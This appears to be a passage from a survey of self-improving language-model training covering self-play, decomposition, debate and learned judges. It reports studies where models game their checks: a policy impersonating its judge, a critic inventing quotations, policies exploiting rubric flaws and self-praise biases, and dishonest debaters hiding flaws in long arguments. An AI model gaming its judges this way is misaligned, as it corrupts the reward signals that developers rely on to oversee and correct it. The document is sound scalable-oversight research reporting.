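The game can't have taught the model any algebra. Liu and colleagues think it taught habits of reasoning, such as working through cases one at a time. GPT-4.1 found that habit in 72% of the game records from late in training and in 71% of the mathematics solutions. The similar rates fit their explanation but don't prove that the games caused the improvement in mathematics. Models that had already been through post-training gained much less, with 2.0 points for an instruction-tuned Llama model and 1.4 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Much of the base model's larger gain may therefore come from learning to use abilities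 it already had.

The opponent had to improve along with the model. Against a fixed Gemini opponent, the model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it learned to exploit that opponent's weaknesses. In self-play the win rate stayed between 50% and 53%.

A shared network also has to pursue opposite goals in the two seats, and one seat may have an advantage. Liu and colleagues handled this by comparing each result with the average for the same game and seat. Without that correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%.

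The next table compares the three systems. They used different sets of benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| System | Starting model | Before | After | How long it improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | levelled off near 200 steps |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | beyond 200 steps |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | beyond 200 steps |
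| R-Zero | Qwen3-Base, 4 billion | 42.6 | 49.9 | three rounds, then a decline |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-Base, 8 billion | 48.6 | 53.7 | score given after three rounds |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-Base, 4 billion | 34.0 | 44.5 | score given after 400 steps |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-Base, 8 billion | 39.5 | 49.6 | score given after 400 steps |

Larger models gained more in Absolute Zero and took longer to start declining in R-Zero. None of the resulting models came close to the best models of their time, let alone the best human mathematicians.

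### What "zero data" means

Papers on these systems often say that they use "zero data", meaning only that people supplied no problems or answers after pretraining on human text. R-Zero instructs the proposer to act as an expert setter of competition problems and to avoid famous problems, which is useful only to a model that has read about such competitions. *LongZero* (2026) later extended the approach to long documents, and *Dr. Zero* (2026) extended it to agents that search for information.

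In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed the human text as well. They started two networks from random weights. One, the generator, writes programs in a tiny language that can in principle express any computation. Each program outputs a string of bytes, and the other network, the learner, trains to predict each next byte.

The generator needs a reward that leads it to useful programs. Difficulty would be a poor choice, because a program can make its output very hard to predict by adding random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program if learning from its output would push the learner's weights along the direction in which they have recently been moving. Leaving out a rescaling, the formula is

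reward = |g · Δ|

where g is the gradient of the learner's prediction error on the new output and Δ is the change in its weights over the second half of training so far. If the learner has already mastered a pattern, g is close to zero. If the output is noise, g points in no consistent direction. Both cases earn little.

The learner became better at predicting real text, images, speech and music, though it never trained on any. Its error followed a power law:

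error = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the compute spent and E is an error floor that more self-play does not lower. For text, α was 0.123, so each tenfold increase in compute removed about a quarter of the error above the floor. Programs drawn at random from the same language helped much less. By round 512, the generator had found a program that produces the Fibonacci numbers, while the researchers found none among 164 million random programs. The learner could also learn simple tasks from examples, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers.

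The networks in these experiments were far from useful language models. They had fewer than 25 million parameters, about a forty-thousandth of Ord's figure for a GPT-4-class model. Training on artificial grammars designed to resemble language worked better than self-play for text and code. Cowsik and colleagues say that self-play cannot supply facts about the world, and they don't see it as a replacement for natural data.

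Self-play may still work as a first stage of training. A network that started from the self-play weights needed 320 million tokens of real audio to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started from random weights. That comparison leaves out the compute used for self-play, which a developer could spread over many later models.

### The case for learning from experience

In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, first author on the AlphaGo Zero paper, and his former teacher Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued more broadly that a system must learn mainly from the results of its own actions if it is to go far beyond people. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites the essay for the point that human questions restrict what a model can learn, because they are finite in number and limited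 in difficulty. That paper's own loop, on tasks without exact answers, sometimes degenerated into "adversarial nonsense".

Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. Four of its six new cofounders had worked with Silver at DeepMind. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes the company as an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it rejects large language models as the route to superintelligence. Investors evidently take the idea seriously, but their funding isn't evidence that it works.

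Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview with the two, Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". The world is vastly more complex than any program that imitates it, so a model trained on such a program learns about a small world that differs from the real one. A simulation can't show how a particular robot's motors will wear, or what another person is thinking. Sutton wants systems to keep learning from the real world for as long as they run, whereas a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release.

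Javed adds that anyone can write a program that produces endless useless synthetic data, so AI companies still need their engineers to choose the useful kind. Javed does think that a system should practise in simulation, provided that it builds the simulator from its own experience and can correct it when a prediction fails.

Sutton's objection is strongest for robots, medicine and dealing with people, and much weaker for Go or pure mathematics, where the "small world" is the whole subject.

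The generator that Cowsik and colleagues built is a partial answer to Javed, because its reward picks out useful programs without anyone reading them. But the researchers still chose that reward themselves, after trying several others, and they used real text and DNA to tune the training settings.

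## Amplification by decomposition and debate

When a model sets its own problems, something external, such as a Python interpreter or Lean, still has to check the answers. But no program can check the answers to many research questions, such as which of two transport plans a city should prefer or which explanation of a puzzling experiment is right. A model could still improve on such questions if many calls to it gave reliably better answers than one call, because it could then be trained to imitate the better answers. The two main proposals for organising those calls are splitting a question into parts and having copies of the model argue.

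### Splitting a question

In iterated amplification, several copies of a model each answer part of a question, and a coordinator (a person or a model) combines their replies into one answer. The copies can split their parts further. The model then trains on the combined answers.

Christiano and colleagues sketch how this might work for choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Each real outcome takes about ten years to arrive, so learning from outcomes would be very slow. Instead, the coordinator asks which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. One level down, the copy working on usefulness generates a subquestion about how many people would travel on each design, and the copy working on cost generates subquestions about construction and running costs.

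Suppose half of design A's passengers have to change lines, while design B runs direct. A copy that forecasts usage counts boardings instead of trips, so it double-counts everyone who changes lines.

| | Design A, as forecast | Design A, in fact | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 60,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per day | $120,000 | $120,000 | $125,000 |
| Cost per trip | $2.00 | $3.00 | $2.50 |

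The usefulness branch relies on the wrong forecast and reports that A carries more people. The cost branch divides by the same forecast and reports that A is cheaper per trip. The coordinator picks A because both replies favor it, although B actually carries more people and is cheaper per trip. Every step after the forecast is correct, and the agreement looks like independent support. Training then teaches the model to prefer A, and the model may reuse that answer when it works on a later question.

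Unrelated mistakes also add up. If an answer needs nine parts and each is right 95% of the time, all nine are right only 63% of the time. Taking the majority answer from three copies on each part would raise that to 94% if the copies' mistakes were independent, but mistakes by copies with the same weights are often correlated.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computational tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network and working out the value of a variable from a chain of definitions. In another task, the model saw a rule σ that sends each of 64 items to some item, and had to say where an item ends up after up to 63 applications. The expert's way of splitting this question was

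σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

To find where x is after 40 steps, the expert asks where it is after 20, then where that item is after another 20.

The expert was a short program rather than a person. It supplied the method for splitting questions and combining replies, and it could look up the simplest facts, such as where one application of σ sends x. If the replies conflicted, it returned a question mark instead of guessing. Nobody gave the model the answers to the hard questions.

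The researchers also trained a model directly on correct answers for comparison. Amplification learned the same tasks with modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. Direct training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification consulted the expert only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, because a second model soon learned to imitate how the expert split questions.

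Accuracy fell a little at each level. The model was always slightly less accurate than the amplified system it imitated. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than the model was at the level below, because it needed several correct replies at once. With questions split exactly and correct facts at the lowest level, the losses stayed small enough for the loop to work.

The experiments show that a loop can be stable without any reward or answer key. But a programmer had already worked out how to split each problem, and Christiano and colleagues say that the results are no evidence of whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

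### Trials with people

Factored cognition is the idea that people or models can solve complex problems by dividing them into parts that each make sense without the rest. *solving math problems by relay* describes a trial from late 2018 in which programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each, then passed their notes and code to someone who had not seen it. The groups solved some problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant sometimes spent the whole ten minutes reading a ten-page document with no clear next step, and made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The organiser thought the trial supported no general conclusion, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could explain the difficulty.

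The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people could check an argument in pieces. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote one claim about each. Roughly half the claims were false. The experts supported every claim with subclaims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and never saw the review. A claim passed only if every step passed.

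Without arguments, the judges did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the procedure accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. However, Ought chose the pass mark and the way of combining judgments after seeing the results, and other settings gave accuracies as low as 55%. One level of argument had an accuracy of 65%, and the difference between one and two levels could be due to chance.

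The mistakes show how an error can get past judges who each see only one step. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. Its subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None stated that the politics caused the excitement, which was in fact about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the expert who wrote the rebuttal could not point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation can show that evidence is missing. At one intermediate setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence.

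### Why debate might favour the truth

Debate gives an opponent a reason to look for the flawed step in an argument. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version in which two copies of a model each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Because one copy wins only if the other loses, they can train by self-play, and the trained model can later answer without a debate.

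Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes two weeks. The judge can decide on that last point without hearing every argument about Alaska and Bali. A debate follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments, and strong opponents have a reason to pick the path that matters.

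The hope for debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Suppose Alice says that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If her two figures add up to her total, at least one is wrong, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after 20 halvings they disagree about a single number, so the judge only has to test whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. These problems include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

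"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment, in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose which pixels to reveal.

### Judges with and without a debate

Later results were mixed. Debate helped judges when debaters could quote from a text the judges could not see, but helped less consistently when the judges could see everything. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from finding evidence rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

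In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of the judges started with the wrong general belief.

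| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after hearing one advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, after a debate, with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate helped people reach the right answer, while hearing from a single advocate did not. But a loop trained on individual verdicts from these debates would still learn the wrong answer about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. When the final question was about a related point instead of the one debated, the improvement could easily have been due to chance.

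When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. So discussion does not automatically favor the right answer, and whether it does may depend on who is judging.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a partial explanation for the mixed record. In its experiments, a strong model attempted programming and logic problems, a critic accepted or disputed each solution, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic raised a combined score for recognising right and wrong solutions by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions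 and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Rebuttals after the first critique added no measurable benefit, so much of debate's apparent benefit may come from having one good critic.

Some judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while stronger judges did about 3% better with debate. The comparison used only one pair of models.

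### Training on the verdicts

More accurate verdicts help a training loop only if they stay accurate while the model trains on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct and was not itself trained. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the known answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that trained on them.

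| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Exact answer checker | 77.3% |

The judge could solve only 66.7% of the problems itself, so the model passed its judge's level even without a critic. But without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Within the first third of training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy later declined. With a critic, accuracy held up. This matters more than the extra two points because developers with no answer key would not know when to stop training to avoid the decline.

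The improvement levelled off about 40% of the way through training and remained smaller than in the run with an answer checker. The critic could also fool the judge. It won almost every debate until the researchers limited the length of its critiques, and it invented quotations when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues have not tested the method on questions without known answers, where a plausible argument may be harder to tell from a sound one.

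### Questions that don't split and arguments too long to check

Critics of decomposition doubt that people can divide most hard problems. Markets and production lines show only that some problems can be divided. A single part that nobody can solve without seeing the whole problem may ruin the answer. If coordinators at every level pass on the most convincing reply, a large tree may also select for convincing errors, even when every copy is honest.

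Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task among copies of a model does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, the model has something to learn from. They add that organisations often outperform their members despite office politics and conflicting interests, and that copies trained only to answer their own questions should have neither problem. Critics answer that even small companies whose staff share a goal struggle to coordinate. A 10% gain is enough for one round, but over many rounds the gains must outweigh the errors that each round passes on.

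Both methods face another difficulty. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it has none. One of those claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Checking random steps hardly helps, because almost all of them are true. In debates about physics, Barnes and Christiano could not find a general way to tell such arguments from long, honest ones.

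Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough for them to search for flaws, or robust enough to hold despite a few flaws. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds that a computation that is short in a form an AI can check may be far too long for the AI to write out in a form a person can check.

Changes to the rules have solved some related problems. In cross-examination, a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent that does not know how the debate continued, which exposes anyone who changes the meaning of an earlier statement. This does not help if neither side knows where the flaw is. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which the side with the correct answer has the better expected result even with limited computation. Theorists have since proposed prover-estimator debate, a further version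 aimed at hidden flaws. Elasky and colleagues used neither in their experiments, so their results are little evidence of whether these remedies work in practice.

### Better judgements and new knowledge

Choosing the better of two answers is useful, but a good answer has to be produced first. To keep creating new knowledge, a loop would have to reach answers it could not reach before, keep errors among them rare, and use them to reach more. No published loop built on decomposition or debate has done this on questions without a verifier. In the 2018 experiments, each round did build on the last, but only on questions whose answers a short program could compute.

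Decomposition has worked better where code can check the parts. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model prepare for one hard programming problem by writing and solving simpler ones. For a target problem about common divisors, the model wrote exercises on counting how many numbers in a list each divisor divides. As in Absolute Zero, running code supplied the correct answers. Training on the exercises raised the share of correct solutions by 35 percentage points, even without a verifier for the target problem. The gains disappeared on problems the original model almost never solved, which a loop would have to solve to produce something new.

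## Learned judges in place of a verifier

Many tasks people give language models have no exact check. Two replies to a worried parent can both be good, and no program can compare them with an answer key. To train on such tasks, developers replace the verifier with a learned judge. The judge can be a reward model trained on human preferences, a language model that applies a written rubric, or the policy itself, grading its own answers or treating its confidence as a score. Any of these may rank ordinary answers fairly well, but a loop also needs the ranking to stay accurate while the policy trains to score higher.

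### Reward models

To build a reward model, developers show people pairs of answers to the same request and ask which is better. A network then learns to give each answer a number r, so that the numbers predict people's choices:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

An answer that scores one point higher should win a comparison about 73% of the time. The reward model can then score new answers without further human input. It learns about quality only from the comparisons people made, so it is most reliable on answers like the ones they saw. Training pushes the policy towards the highest-scoring answers, which may be unlike any that people compared. Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while real quality falls.

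Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are good, and a judge is right 80% of the time about both good and bad answers. Each round keeps the answers the judge approves and trains the policy to produce them in the same proportions. The judge approves a random 80% of the good answers, and the outcome depends on which bad answers it approves. If its errors are random, every bad answer has a 20% chance of approval. Its errors are learnable if a fifth of the bad answers share some feature, such as a confident tone, and the judge approves all of those and rejects the rest.

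| Rounds | Good answers, random errors | Good answers, learnable errors | Judge's approval rate, learnable errors | Judge's accuracy, learnable errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 44% | 80% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 85% | 58% |
| 2 | 91% | 68% | 86% | 54% |
| 5 | over 99% | 52% | 90% | 42% |
| 10 | over 99% | 26% | 95% | 21% |

The two cases look identical after one round. But by then, every bad answer left in the learnable case has the confident tone, so bad answers always pass, while good ones pass only 80% of the time. The same judge is now less accurate because the policy's answers have changed. A developer who watched only the approval rate would see steady progress.

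*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a rule for random errors. Let J be the chance that the judge approves a good answer minus the chance that it approves a bad one. The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. In the example, J starts at 0.6 and stays there with random errors, but falls to −0.2 after one round with learnable errors.

Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that random reward errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger can cause a plateau or a collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. In one experiment they describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A 7-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Tolerance varies, however, and a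 Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed. Egashira and colleagues instead planted an error that rewarded wrong answers containing one particular word. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error. When another planted error rewarded the exploit only half the time, the exploit did not spread.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline by letting a fixed "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained policies against other reward models and tracked the gold score, which rose and then fell along a curve:

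gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β). The policy therefore performs best at about 37% of the d at which it has lost all its gains. Larger policies performed better overall but over-optimised by about the same amount.

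*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Overoptimisation therefore still occurs without a separate reward model. More human comparisons should let a policy train for longer before its performance peaks, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for how the amount of preference data affects the curve.

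### Rubrics

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid and gives each item a weight. A language model checks the answer against each item, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever gives 5 points for saying when to see a doctor, 3 for a correct dose and 2 for not recommending antibiotics. An answer that meets the first two criteria but recommends antibiotics scores 0.8. The quality of the score depends on both the rubric and the model that applies it, and the model being trained can learn to exploit flaws in either.

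In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Their weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three much stronger models on 83% of medical rubric items and 76% of scientific ones, close to the 80% in the example above. At each checkpoint, they examined the items for which the trained model had just started to earn credit. The share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the trained model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

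A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of items. Its share of wrong credits stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend, and the policy's HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training.

A stronger judge didn't fix the flaws in the rubrics. The panel preferred answers from the model trained with the stronger medical judge on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, and little of it penalised errors or padding. The trained model's answers became more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The panel is also made up of models, so it may share some of the judge's blind spots.

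The decline can start late. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reference score of a model trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31% on unfamiliar questions near step 240, then fell while the rubric score climbed to 72%. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave the judge a known bias in each of eight runs, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six runs, after 68 to 478 steps, and did so sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. On HealthBench, training with the unaltered judge raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. A short run can therefore look sound only because the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit the judge's flaws.

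### Self-grading and confidence

A policy that grades its own answers depends on the generation-verification gap, and Song and colleagues found that this gap can close within a few rounds. The grader may also share the misconception that produced a wrong answer, as can happen with a majority vote.

An even simpler signal is the model's own confidence, measured for example by the average log-probability that the policy gives to an answer's tokens. Rewarding confidence helps only where the model tends to be right when it is sure. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on confidence and on agreement between samples, and showed that all of them sharpen the preferences the model started with. Every method improved the model at first and then made it worse, and when the decline began depended more on the starting model than on the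 training settings. Training on a small set of problems avoided the decline.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why the number of problems matters. The problems share one network, so sharpening the answer to one also shifts the answers to others. The paper found more collapse with larger training sets and with models that started out less certain. Models that started out confident never collapsed, even in much longer training, though a model that avoids collapse can still be confidently wrong.

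He and colleagues got more encouraging results when a model checked its own answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving. Performance kept improving without the usual collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary. The evidence also comes from the kind of task where a verifier is easiest to build.

### Three self-play systems

Researchers in 2026 built several self-play systems for open-ended tasks. The simplest reward is in *G-Zero*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026). A proposer writes a question and a hint. A second model, the generator, answers without seeing the hint, and the system measures how much less likely that answer becomes once the generator has read it:

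δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log p(token, without hint) − log p(token, with hint)]

If the generator gives each token a probability of 0.50 without the hint and 0.40 with it, δ is log(0.50/0.40), or about 0.22. The proposer trains to make δ large, with penalties for long hints and repetitive questions. The generator then answers each question with and without the hint, and DPO trains it to prefer the answer written with the hint. This step uses only the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, partly because a very large shift may mean the hint gave the answer away.

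δ does not measure whether an answer got better. If the generator follows a false hint, its answer also changes, and training would then teach it the mistake. The theoretical guarantee in *G-Zero* therefore requires that answers written with hints almost always be better. After two rounds, the average over seven measures rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

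*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) brings in outside information instead. In its system, POP, a single model reads a document from a pretraining corpus, such as a medical article or a book abstract, and writes a question based on it. The same model then answers the question up to 32 times without the document. With the document in view again, it writes a rubric of up to five items, copying in correct facts where there are any, and grades the answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to prefer the highest-graded answer to the lowest-graded one.

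The document gives the grader knowledge that the solver lacks, so the generation-verification gap doesn't depend only on the model's judgment. When a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the same answers, it agreed with POP about which answer was better in 85% of the best-worst pairs. But across all the answers to a question, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.34. POP's main experiments made a single pass, so they show that one round of training helps, but not that repeated rounds would keep helping.

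Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, train the judge as well. Each round has three stages:

1. The challenger, J-Zero's proposer, learns to write tasks on which the judge gives the solver low scores.
2. The solver learns to raise its scores on the tasks where they vary most.
3. The judge trains on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it.

Half of the judge's training pairs rank the solver's answer above the challenger's answer to the same task, because only the solver is trained to answer well. The other half use the idea behind iterated amplification. The challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the answers. The judge learns to prefer the combined answer to one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

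Chu and colleagues checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8. It rated the solver's answer above the challenger's in 88% of pairs at first and in about 66% later. It rated the combined answer as better in only 21% of pairs in the first round and in fewer than half until the fourth, so most of those labels were wrong early on. The combined answer's share later rose to 70–80%.

The table compares the three systems on two kinds of benchmark. IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to compare each answer with another model's.

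| System | Starting model | IFEval | Chat benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.1 → 43.8 | AlpacaEval, 8.9 → 8.5 |
| G-Zero | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 58.4 → 59.5 | AlpacaEval, 24.1 → 27.9 |
| POP | Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.8 → 36.7 | Arena-Hard, 12.3 → 16.2 |
| POP | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.3 → 72.3 | Arena-Hard, 50.1 → 53.8 |
| J-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.1 → 50.7 | AlpacaEval, 6.2 → 28.6 |
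| J-Zero | Qwen3-8B-Base | 46.4 → 49.7 | AlpacaEval, 12.9 → 33.5 |

POP raised the base model's score from 26.7 to 29.6 and the instruction-tuned model's from 40.4 to 41.1 on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1-mini graded answers with rubrics written by human experts.

J-Zero's 4-billion-parameter model improved for ten rounds, while G-Zero and the majority-vote system R-Zero peaked after two in the same comparison. J-Zero's average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. But the gain depended heavily on the starting model. When J-Zero started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the open-ended average rose only from 17.0 to 17.3.

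J-Zero's judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model already trained on a large set of human preferences, so the method relies on earlier human data despite its "zero data" label. Chu and colleagues also stopped each run when its benchmark scores began to fall, using an outside signal that the loop itself did not have.

### Does skill in mathematics carry over?

If training on mathematics and code improved open-ended work enough, a loop might not need a learned judge. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer in both directions. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Base and using the same training algorithm, they trained one model on 5,000 competition problems with an exact verifier and another on 5,000 chat requests with a reward model that never saw a correct answer.

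| Benchmark | Before training | Mathematics with a verifier | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024–2026 (mathematics) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

Skill carried over only partly from mathematics to chat. More problems with checkable answers didn't close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Changing only the reward didn't close the gap either, as the AlpacaEval score reached 34.3 when the reward model scored answers to the competition problems. The large gains required both open-ended requests and a judge that could distinguish good replies from poor ones. An 8-billion-parameter model showed the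 same pattern.

Language models scored both chat benchmarks, and the size of the gap between the two runs depends on which model does the scoring. When Gemini 3.8 Flash scored AlpacaEval, the results fell to 8.9 for the mathematics run and 21.9 for the chat run. The chat run still led, but by 13 points instead of 31.

In the other direction, chat training improved mathematics almost as much as mathematics training did. As few as 1,000 chat requests raised the model's MATH500 score to 76.4. Chat requests can't have taught the model much about competition problems, so these short runs probably drew out ability it already had from pretraining. The study is good evidence that training in one field can make a model more reliable in another, but weak evidence that new skill gained by going beyond human mathematics would carry over to medicine or politics.

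J-Zero's largest gain was on AlpacaEval, where it raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 6.2 to 28.6. Training the same model on mathematics alone raised it from 4.3 to 29.9. Different models scored the two results, so the comparison is rough, but much of J-Zero's gain may be what almost any reinforcement learning would produce in this base model.

### Can a judge keep up with its policy?

People learn from imperfect checks too. Teachers mark some right answers wrong and referees miss errors in papers, yet students and sciences still make progress. The experiments with random errors show that a policy can also learn from a judge that is often wrong, if the policy can't predict the mistakes. But people usually face several checks with different weaknesses, and some of those checks come from the world, as when a bridge collapses after an engineer approved it. Adding more model judges provides less protection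 than it seems to. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges carry about as much information as two independent votes. A policy also has far more opportunities than a student to find a judge's weaknesses, since even a short training run gives it tens of thousands of scores.

A fixed judge may be good enough while it is much stronger than the policy, as GPT-OSS-120B was for the 7-billion-parameter model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained. But this is another form of help from a teacher, and a lab with the strongest model has no stronger one to use as a judge. A loop that goes beyond human level on open-ended questions would need a judge that improves too.

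J-Zero provides the most direct evidence that this is possible. With the judge frozen, the solver kept pace with one whose judge was also trained for three rounds, then levelled off, ending at 16.4 on open-ended tasks instead of 20.8. The trained judge also improved on RM-Bench, an independent test for reward models, from 92.6% to 94.0%. The gain was larger, from 85.1% to 89.9%, on pairs in which the worse answer has the more polished style. A policy could exploit a judge that makes mistakes on such pairs.

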